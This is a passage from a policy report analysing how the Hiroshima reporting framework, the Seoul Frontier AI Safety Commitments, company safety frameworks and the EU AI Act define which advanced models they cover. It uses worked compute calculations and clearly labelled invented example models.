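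Google wrote mostly about its "frontier models", a term used in the White House and Seoul texts but not in the code. Asked about significant releases, it pointed to its annual Responsible AI Progress Report, which describes progress across many models and products. Google also said that it regularly publishes model cards and technical reports, but did not specify which releases get one. Nine days earlier, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) had accused the company of breaking its promises over that model.

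KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company whose subsidiary ELYZA develops models, classifies risks by use case, not by how powerful a model is. It distinguishes advanced AI systems from others but doesn't explain how. For advanced systems, it shares terms of use with users but doesn't publish them. This appears to fall short of the code's action on public reports, but KDDI could reply that none of its releases is significant, which would be hard to disprove.

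TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that provides outsourced customer service and IT, took part in the framework for advanced AI systems. But according to Bogen and colleagues, it marked several sections of the questionnaire as not applicable because it does not deploy such systems. It does keep an inventory of "all tools involving AI" and grades them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act.

The OECD published the report from Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, on the same terms as those from Google and OpenAI. It describes a plan for governing AI in schools that no school had yet put into practice. Its sole author notes that he does not personally train foundation models.

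These five are not unusual in giving few details about particular releases. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports published by late November 2025 and found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and only one wrote mainly about individual models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and most didn't clearly separate what an organisation already does from what it plans to do. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, and some said they hadn't known whether to write about individual models or company policy.

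### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026 to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). It still follows the code's 11 actions. Respondents to the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* first choose one or more roles, such as model developer, application developer or deployer, and each question is marked with the roles it suits. Many questions now have boxes to tick, which should make the answers easier to compare.

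The roles help companies that only use AI, which no longer have to work out how to answer questions about training data. But they sort organisations by what they do, so a developer of a tiny model gets the same label as a developer of the world's best one. The description of model developers refers to foundation models without requiring them to be advanced. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the current introduction to the scheme, invites developers, deployers and providers from "across the AI value chain", so the framework has moved further from the code's original audience.

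Participation grew from 25 reports in 2025 to 35 in 2026, up to 19 November, according to the OECD's public list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the preparatory school all reported again. The newcomers include Cohere, a Canadian model developer, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo.

### Is the breadth useful?

The argument for a broad term is that it covers organisations a narrow one would miss and remains applicable as AI changes. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said the abstract definition had let the framework accommodate improved small models, products built on openly available models, and AI agents. A compute threshold set in October 2023 could easily have excluded some of these. Several of the companies also found that writing a report helped their departments coordinate, which is a benefit even for a company with no system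 near the frontier.

The participation figures are a weaker argument about safety than they seem, though, because many of the extra participants have little to report about powerful systems, and the companies that do have such systems can still stay away. Ema and colleagues list Meta and Mistral AI among the organisations that helped to shape the framework, but neither has a report on the OECD's list. OECD (2025) presented its analysis of the first reports as evidence about "leading AI developers", although the participants included advisory firms and educational institutions.

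Some breaches of the code would be clear even though the term is loose, so the view that no one could show that a company has failed to comply goes slightly too far. If a leading laboratory released a new flagship, advertised it as its best model ever and never published a safety report, it would be going against the code on any sensible reading of "advanced" and "significant". Compliance is harder to judge for cheaper models, minor upgrades and late reports, where disputes are most likely.

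The OECD has no role in settling such disputes. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its submission. On the second ground, the OECD compares a company's conduct with a description of its practices whose scope the company chose. A company that promises system cards only for releases that advance the frontier can publish none for its other releases and remain consistent with its submission, even if the code would require more.

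The breadth of "advanced AI systems" is probably not the main weakness, because even under a strict definition each company would decide which of its releases were significant, and outsiders would have to guess what it had decided. Bogen and colleagues recommend a set of minimum reporting expectations and clearer guidance on which questions apply to whom. Companies may resist anything that makes them easier to compare. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking, some objected strongly. The OECD could make a smaller change that would help more with the problem of scope, by asking each developer to list the year's releases, mark the ones it considered significant and explain why it left out the others.

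## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 went further than the White House signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining the level at which it would consider severe risks from its models intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If a company can't keep a model's risks below that level, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. A two-sentence footnote defines which models the commitments cover. British officials had written most of its first sentence eight months earlier to set the scope of a summit's discussions.

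### The Bletchley definition

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three documents from the summit define frontier AI, but they treat narrow AI (systems designed for one task or a small set of tasks) differently.

The earliest definition is in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event published on 26 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government also planned to discuss some potentially dangerous narrow AI at the summit, but didn't call it frontier AI.

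The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper uses the same definition and adds examples. It counts the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI, but not AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or the image generator DALL·E 3. The July White House clause, by contrast, had given image generators their own baseline.

The third document, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is a joint statement by 28 countries and the European Union. Its definition of the frontier does include some narrow AI, if the system "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" and matches or exceeds today's most advanced models. It's unclear how a narrow system could meet the second condition. A program that designs proteins will never match a chatbot at translation, so the countries presumably meant that a narrow system should match the best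 models at its own task.

Infosecurity Magazine reported calls for the summit to look beyond frontier AI. In its introduction, the UK government justified the narrower focus by saying that other international and domestic processes were better placed to deal with harms such as bias and misinformation. That is a fair reason to keep the agenda short for a two-day meeting of about 100 people, but a weaker reason to limit a standing promise by companies, which sell the excluded products all year.

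### What changed in Seoul

The Seoul footnote follows the September introduction almost word for word.

| | Introduction, September 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul footnote, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the definition covers | "models" | "models" | "models or systems" |
| Range of tasks | "can perform" a wide variety | "could perform" a wide variety | "can perform" a wide variety |
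| Dangerous narrow AI | on the agenda, but not called frontier | part of the frontier | not mentioned |
| Foundation models | "most often" (in the glossary) | "including" | not mentioned |
| Standard of comparison | "today's most advanced models" | "today's most advanced models" | "the most advanced models" |

The biggest omission from the Seoul definition is narrow AI. The British and South Korean governments, which brokered the text, had agreed at Bletchley that harmful narrow systems could belong to the frontier. The Seoul text, published six months later, covers only general-purpose AI, so companies made no commitments in it about a specialised program for designing toxins, however capable. The text contains no explanation for the change. The companies may have refused to go further, or the drafters may have copied the older paper.

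The words "or systems" make the definition broader. A model given a web browser, a way to run code and software that breaks a job into steps may do things that it can't do alone. The UK government's discussion paper notes that such additions cost little compared with training, so many organisations could make them. The footnote compares systems with the most advanced *models*, so read literally, it could count a weaker model with excellent tools as a frontier system if the combination performs as well as the best model does without tools. The wording also covers companies that build on someone else's model. If a signatory sells an assistant based on the world's best model, the assistant is probably a frontier system, and the signatory has to assess its risks even though it didn't train the model.

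Replacing "today's" with "the" affects whether the baseline is fixed or moving. "Today's most advanced models" could easily have meant the most advanced models as of 21 May 2024, when companies signed the text, whereas "the most advanced models" more naturally means the best ones at whatever time a company applies the definition. The Seoul text therefore supports a moving baseline more clearly than the July White House clause, which lists named models.

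### Why "match" matters

The Seoul definition applies to the second and third developers to reach the leader's level of capability, whereas the July White House clause places no obligations on a developer that only matches the leader.

Models that only match the most advanced ones should be included because their safeguards matter just as much. If one company releases a model that can help a novice make a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable one three months later, a malicious user will choose whichever has the weaker safeguards. The EU AI Act uses wording very similar to that of the commitments.

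How many models the word "match" adds depends on how strictly a company reads it. Among the invented releases from Heron, Kestrel and Wren, a strict reading with a moving baseline adds only Kestrel 2, which ties with the leader at 60 points. Kestrel 3 falls two points short of the best score on the market and Heron 3 falls one point short, so neither is covered. Exact ties are rare, and a one-point gap on a real benchmark may be noise.

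The plural "models" allows a looser reading, in which a new model only has to match one of a leading group. The British examples from 2023 support this reading, because officials counted the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI even though the three were probably not all equally capable. If the group consists of each leading company's best model, Kestrel 3 and Heron 3 are both in it. But this reading requires a limit on the size of the group, which the footnote doesn't set.

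The phrase "the capabilities present in" is also unclear. The July clause covered models that were more powerful "overall", but the Seoul footnote refers to capabilities, in the plural, without saying how many a model has to match. If a model has to match the leaders at everything, almost none will qualify, because even the best model is usually worse than some rival at something. Dozens might qualify if matching them at one thing is enough. Most readers will probably settle on overall ability, as in the White House text, but a company that wants to avoid the commitments for a model that excels only at chemistry could argue that a model has to match the leaders at everything.

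### Frontier models only

The footnote's second sentence specifies that references to AI models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only". This is clearer than the July clause, which applied where commitments mentioned "particular models" but did not identify those commitments. Several of the eight numbered Seoul commitments refer only to "a model or system", so without the footnote's restriction a signatory could have had to carry out a full risk assessment for a non-frontier system such as a spam filter.

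Companies promise to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe, but this promise covers only their frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, welcomed the commitment in the UK government's announcement. The promise to report publicly on what a model can do, where it fails and what people should use it for also covers only frontier models. It sets no deadline for reporting, which became important in the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

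The limit may not apply to the companies' promises to help users tell whether sound or images come from AI and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Neither promise refers to a model or system, so the second sentence arguably doesn't restrict them. But the UK government text introduces both as best practices "related to frontier AI safety". A company that makes only image generators could argue from those words that it doesn't have to mark its images as AI-generated.

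The limit is hard to apply early in a model's development. Companies promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Until training ends, a company can only guess whether its model will match the best models available many months later. A careful company would assume that it will, but one that expects its model to fall slightly short could postpone the assessment and then find that the model is among the best.

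A more serious mismatch is that the thresholds each company must set for intolerable risk would normally stay fixed until the company revises them, while the definition of frontier AI depends on what its rivals do. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Suppose another signatory reaches the same level two years later, when the leaders are far ahead. On a moving baseline, its model isn't frontier AI, so the promise not to deploy it without adequate safeguards doesn't apply, even though the model could break into the same systems.

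### What the footnote leaves undefined

The UK government's introduction mentioned work to "specifically identify where the frontier of AI development currently is". The Seoul commitments do not refer to a published list of models or scores that signatories could use for comparison, and they do not name any tests. Two companies could therefore choose different benchmarks and disagree in good faith about whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

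The footnote also doesn't limit the comparison to released models, whereas the example in the July clause did. If the most advanced models include those that companies are still testing privately, a signatory can't know what its own model must match to count as frontier AI. It could even argue that its new flagship, the best on the market, isn't covered because a rival has a more capable model in its laboratory. The word "released" would have ruled out that argument, though it would be a poor one for a company to make in public.

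The text doesn't specify when a company should compare its model with others. The company might do so when training starts, when training ends or on launch day, and a rival's release in between can change whether the model counts as frontier AI. Its status can also be unclear after launch. If Heron 2 was frontier AI in spring and Wren 2 overtakes it in autumn, Heron may conclude that it no longer has to monitor Heron 2's risks.

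The commitments make more sense if a model stays covered once it has qualified, even after a competitor launches something better. Companies promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which would mean little if the promise lapsed with each such launch. One more sentence in the text would have made this certain.

No one has the job of settling these questions. Signatories must, however, explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics help judge whether a company keeps to its framework. A company could therefore let an outside body decide which of its models are frontier AI, or it could say that it involves no outsiders.

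### Signatories behind the leaders

The definition looks stranger beside the list of signatories, which includes IBM, Samsung Electronics, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

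On a strict reading, a signatory whose best model is always ten points behind the leader has no frontier models, so it has nothing to assess, report or withhold. The White House had already addressed this problem in September 2023 by comparing each company's new model with that company's own previous best. The Seoul drafters had that example available but used an industry-wide comparison.

A signatory whose models trail the frontier arguably owes no safety framework. The companies promise to develop "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly and to publish a framework that shows how they have done so, and a company without such models has nothing to show. But it would be odd for a company to sign a document that doesn't apply to it, and the text lists every signatory as having undertaken to publish a framework by the Paris summit.

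*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation research group METR, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve are Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. METR (2025) had listed the same twelve companies in March, so no others had published a framework in the nine months after the deadline.

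The count doesn't show why the eight were missing, and some may have published safety policies that METR doesn't class as frameworks of this kind. But it fits what one would expect from the definition, since most of the companies with a strong claim to be at the frontier did publish. Naver and the Abu Dhabi company G42 published too, although they could have argued that the definition didn't cover their models. The Paris summit can't have added much pressure. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, writes that the rhetoric there emphasised AI's benefits over its risks and that the future of the commitments had become uncertain.

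### Which models the company frameworks cover

A company's framework has its own scope rule, which matters more in practice than the commitments' footnote because staff apply it to each release. OpenAI, Microsoft, G42 and Naver each use a different rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't already address. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. One of them, for example, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI lists four kinds of deployment that count:

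- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capabilities, including important ones that only its own staff use
- an existing model whose conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer fit, for instance because OpenAI publishes the weights
- a minor update or a smaller model derived from a larger one, if its capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly

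OpenAI's list is broader than the Seoul footnote in some ways, since it includes internal agents and changes to old models. It also covers any model, however far behind the leaders, that might cross a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. But OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model" in the list, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides ambiguous cases. OpenAI promises to publish its results only for "major deployments", so it may test other models under the framework without publishing what it finds.

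OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a dangerous model if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. This changes only the required safeguards and keeps the model in scope, whereas a moving baseline would take it out of scope.

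The April 2025 wording may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the framework, and it placed Astra at that level. OpenAI had also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), on 28 May to meet its legal duties. This document takes its scope from Californian and EU law, including their compute thresholds, while the older framework doesn't depend on such thresholds. OpenAI therefore now uses two definitions of the models it has to examine, both different from the Seoul definition.

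Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. Models that show frontier capabilities then get a deeper assessment for specific dangers. This is the closest of the four to the Seoul approach, because Microsoft uses general ability to decide which models get the deeper assessment.

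G42's framework, also from February 2025, includes a shortcut suited to a company behind the leaders. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model, and evaluations have shown that the other model is clearly below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is too. This resembles the hybrid that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023, in which the baseline is the most capable model that tests have shown to be safe. The shortcut saves a lot of work, but it relies on the other developer's tests being right and on public benchmarks tracking dangerous skills. It also becomes less useful as the leaders' models cross the thresholds, since G42 couldn't, for example, clear a model on cyberattacks by showing that it was weaker than Astra.

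In its June 2024 framework, Naver planned to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. Like the September White House clause, the sixfold test compares a company's systems with its own earlier ones. Unlike the Seoul footnote, Naver's rule calls for regular assessments even if the company never catches up with the leaders.

### Adding a year

Two proposals also compare a model with those of other companies but allow it to be somewhat behind. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". A January 2026 auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues counts a model or system as frontier if it is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

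The invented releases show what changes over a year. Suppose Heron launched its 60-point model six months before signing day and the seven later releases came out in the months listed below. The July and Seoul columns both use a strict reading and a moving baseline.

| Release | Months after signing | Score | Best on the market | Best at least a year old | July clause | Seoul | Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
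|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Lite | 7 | 58 | 60 | 60 | out | out | out | out |
| Kestrel 2 | 8 | 60 | 60 | 60 | out | in | out | in |
| Heron 2 | 9 | 68 | 60 | 60 | in | in | in | in |
| Kestrel 3 | 12 | 66 | 68 | 60 | out | out | in | in |
| Heron 2 Mini | 14 | 62 | 68 | 60 | out | out | in | in |
| Wren 2 | 20 | 75 | 68 | 60 | in | in | in | in |
| Heron 3 | 22 | 74 | 75 | 68 | out | out | in | in |

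The Seoul definition covers three of the seven models, the Forum's covers five, and the auditing paper's covers six. The two proposals differ only on Kestrel 2, because the Forum requires a model to beat the best model available a year earlier, while Brundage and colleagues also accept a tie. Both cover Heron 3, which Seoul excludes because a rival launched a slightly better model two months earlier. Both can still exclude a model that is released too late. They would have excluded Heron 2 Mini, which scored 62 points, if Heron had waited until month 21 to release it, because Heron 2 would have been on the market for a year by then.

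How far a model can trail the leader and still be covered depends on the pace of progress. If the best score rises by five points a year, the window covers only models within about five points of the leader, but if it rises by thirty, the window also covers much weaker models. There is some justification for basing the rule on time in wide use. One argument for a narrow scope is that the public has had time to learn what older models can do, and time in wide use is a rough measure of that.

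The Forum's wording fixes two other gaps in the Seoul footnote. It compares a new model only with widely deployed ones, so rivals' secret models don't count. It also lets a model qualify on "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments", which suggests that a model with mediocre general scores could count as frontier if it is unusually good at something dangerous. But the Forum wrote this definition to decide which companies may join it. Companies might read the same words more narrowly in a safety commitment, where qualifying would bring them extra work instead of membership.

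Brundage and colleagues reduce that incentive by varying the level of audit between companies. They recommend their first level, equal to the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to move up soon to a second level, in which auditors see more private information and rely less on what the companies tell them. A signatory ten months behind the leader would then still have duties under the definition, but lighter ones than the leader has.

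A one-year window still wouldn't cover a signatory's model that matches Astra's hacking ability two years later. A rule like OpenAI's works better for that model because it depends on whether the model might cross a danger threshold, regardless of how many others already have. The Seoul commitments already require each company to set such thresholds, so the drafters could have extended the footnote to any model with a plausible chance of reaching one.

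## The EU AI Act's models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and defines the models it regulates most strictly in almost the same words as the Seoul footnote. But the Act is binding, and a regulator can overrule a company that reads the definition too narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

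### The definitions

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before launch.

A model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed" those "recorded in" the leading general-purpose models. As in the Seoul commitments, a model that only equals the leaders qualifies, and the definition doesn't specify how many capabilities it must match. But the Seoul footnote referred to capabilities "present in" the most advanced models. An ability that a rival has seen only in private tests is arguably not "recorded", so a company has less room to argue that a rival's secret model sets the standard.

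A systemic risk is one specific to these high-impact capabilities, so a harm that an ordinary chatbot could cause just as easily, such as spam, probably isn't systemic however common it becomes. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

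The systemic-risk category covers only models, not the systems built on them. A company that builds an assistant on another developer's model is normally just the provider of a system, and the model's developer keeps the duties for the model. Under the Seoul text, by contrast, the assistant itself could count as frontier AI.

### Whether the voluntary texts came first

The dates only partly support the claim that the voluntary commitments anticipated the EU definition. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament's draft of June 2023 regulated foundation models without a separate tier for the most capable. By 9 December 2023, when the negotiators reached a political agreement, the Council was calling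 the top tier "high-impact" models. The term "high-impact" therefore probably entered the negotiations in the second half of 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit.

The British government published its "match or exceed" wording in September 2023, before that agreement. The Parliament approved the final text of the Act, including "match or exceed", on 13 March 2024, about ten weeks before the companies signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May. The Council gave its final approval to the Act on the day of the signing.

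The July 2023 White House clause and the Hiroshima code both select models by how they compare with the best, but neither contains the EU's test. The White House clause excludes models that only equal the best, and the Hiroshima code has no rule for comparing models.

The remaining possible source is the British papers, which set the agenda for a summit and committed no company to anything. The EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so its officials knew the wording and could plausibly have borrowed it. But shared wording is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who wanted to cover the leading models and any that equal them might write something similar. A negotiating draft or a participant's account that linked the two texts would be much stronger evidence.

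### From a comparison to a procedure

A regulator with only the "match or exceed" test would face the same problems as a Seoul signatory. The European Commission's *Article 51* adds a presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its total training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Capability is still the legal criterion, and the compute threshold determines who bears the burden of proof.

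Of the four invented models introduced at the start of this report, Alder, Birch and Cedar are above this threshold and Dogwood is below it. The developers of the first three must notify the European Commission. *Article 52* gives them two weeks from when the model meets the requirement, or from when they learn that it will. Since companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. Developers therefore don't have to guess at this stage whether a model is covered, as they would under the Seoul definition.

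A developer can contest the presumption in its notification. Birch scored 74 when the best model on the market scored 80, so its developer could argue that Birch doesn't match the most advanced models. It would have to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission would compare Birch with the most advanced models at the time of notification, because it doesn't regard the standard as a fixed level of capability. It would also consider how far Birch exceeds the threshold. Birch's 2 × 10^26 FLOP is twenty times the threshold, which would make the presumption harder to rebut.

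A developer can't keep a dangerous model out of the category by arguing that safeguards make it safe. The developer must meet all the duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts its arguments, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists factors the Commission may consider, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore designate Dogwood, the weak model that its developer builds into every phone, if its impact were great enough. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

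Article 52 provides no equivalent request for a model that entered the category through the presumption. Such a model seems to stay in the category even after better ones appear, and its provider has to keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. The Seoul text left open whether a model stays covered once better ones appear.

The procedure works less well for a very capable model that needed little compute. Suppose a developer matches the world's best model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Article 51, the new model has high-impact capabilities, so the developer must meet all the duties. But the guidelines treat compute as the only trigger for notification until the Commission adopts other indicators. The developer would therefore not have to notify the Commission, which would have to discover the model itself.

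### Counting the compute

The Act gives no numerical threshold for whether a model is general-purpose. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. This is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and neither is one that only plays chess or models the weather. An image generator may be general-purpose, although the British paper of October 2023 did not count DALL·E 3 as frontier AI.

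For a standard large language model, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just enough to count as general-purpose. Another is larger, with 3.8 billion parameters, but has only 3.3 trillion tokens, so it falls short at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

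The same formula applies to the higher threshold. An invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below the line. But companies also have to count the compute they used to generate private synthetic data, including data they threw away. Suppose the developer had another 100-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth for the training set. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so this adds:

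2 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. The guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, so two honest developers with nearly identical models could arrive at estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's example uses Nvidia H100 chips, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes they achieve half of that. At this rate, 10,000 of them would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

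### Modified and similar models

When a company updates its own model, the Commission considers it the same model. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the company does to the model afterwards. An update therefore doesn't require a new classification, but the company has to keep the documents current and continue the risk assessment.

Small versions of a model are harder to classify. The guidelines mention distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs, as one reason to interpret "model" broadly. On that view, Heron 2 Mini might be part of Heron 2. But if Heron gave Mini its own large pre-training run, it would look like a new model with its own compute total.

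The rule is different when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For example, if the original has systemic risk and took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is well below the limit of 2 × 10^25 and takes on no duties for the model. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same company would be a provider and have to notify the Commission. The substitute limit is lower than the real one for any original model above 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that doesn't disclose its training compute can make the rule stricter for companies that modify its model.

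In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described a case in which one developer stops training a model just below a threshold and another trains it past that point. The one-third rule works poorly here. If the first developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the second adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds the threshold, but the second developer isn't a provider under the rule because it has used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat it as one, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third limit for now.

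Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. The European Commission expects companies that don't follow the code to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The code requires less work for models that resemble earlier ones. For a particular risk, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if the model does no better than a suitable reference model on quick benchmarks, creates no materially different way for the harm to happen and has no known feature that would increase the risk. The signatory then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

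This resembles G42's shortcut, but G42 can rely on another developer's published tests. Under the code, a signatory must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, so it will usually choose one of its own models. The new model is also still covered by the Act, though its provider has less to do.

### The argument about compute thresholds

Training compute is a reasonable first estimate of a model's capability because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. But better algorithms now produce the same ability from less compute, and developers have other ways to stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model and using more compute when the model answers. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP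 of training in one model might take only 10^24 in another that reasons for longer or generates many answers and picks the best. The EU presumption would then cover only the first model.

Under the EU's counting rules, a developer that starts from existing weights has to include the compute that went into them, along with any fine-tuning before release. Compute at run time doesn't count, and in distillation the developer can leave out the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. A student model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore stay below the threshold even if its parent took 10^26. This exclusion is reasonable, because without it every tiny student of a huge model would be over the threshold, including the weak ones. But it can also let a student that keeps most of its parent's ability stay below the threshold.

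The main argument for defining models by training compute is that the alternatives are harder to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes large training runs as quantifiable, and as detectable because they need a lot of power and equipment. Ansari adds that regulators still rely on figures the companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Even so, a company that reports a false figure has misstated a fact, rather than just taken a narrow view of which models are "most advanced".

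Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari also summarises in *Beyond Training*, calls compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Her objection is strong against a law that relies on compute alone, but weaker against the EU Act, because the developer of a weak model can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that needed little compute. Ansari likewise thinks thresholds are useful for screening but insufficient alone. I would add that the two corrections aren't equally reliable, because a developer has more incentive to report that its model is weak than to report that a model below the threshold is dangerous.

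### The position in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

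The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this timetable for models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is for. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, and Ansari listed the same figure as in force in September.

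Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, according to the same article, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, without reopening the Act.

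Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. If that pace had continued since the political agreement of December 2023, leading models would now use 64 times as much compute as they did then. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly, but at that pace even 10^26 would be well below the frontier.

The Act gives two examples of reasons to adjust the threshold: more efficient hardware and better algorithms. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while Anderljung and colleagues argued that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Raising it fits the Act better because the legal test compares a model with the best models of its time. It would also spare the Commission a long series of rebuttals from developers of ordinary models.

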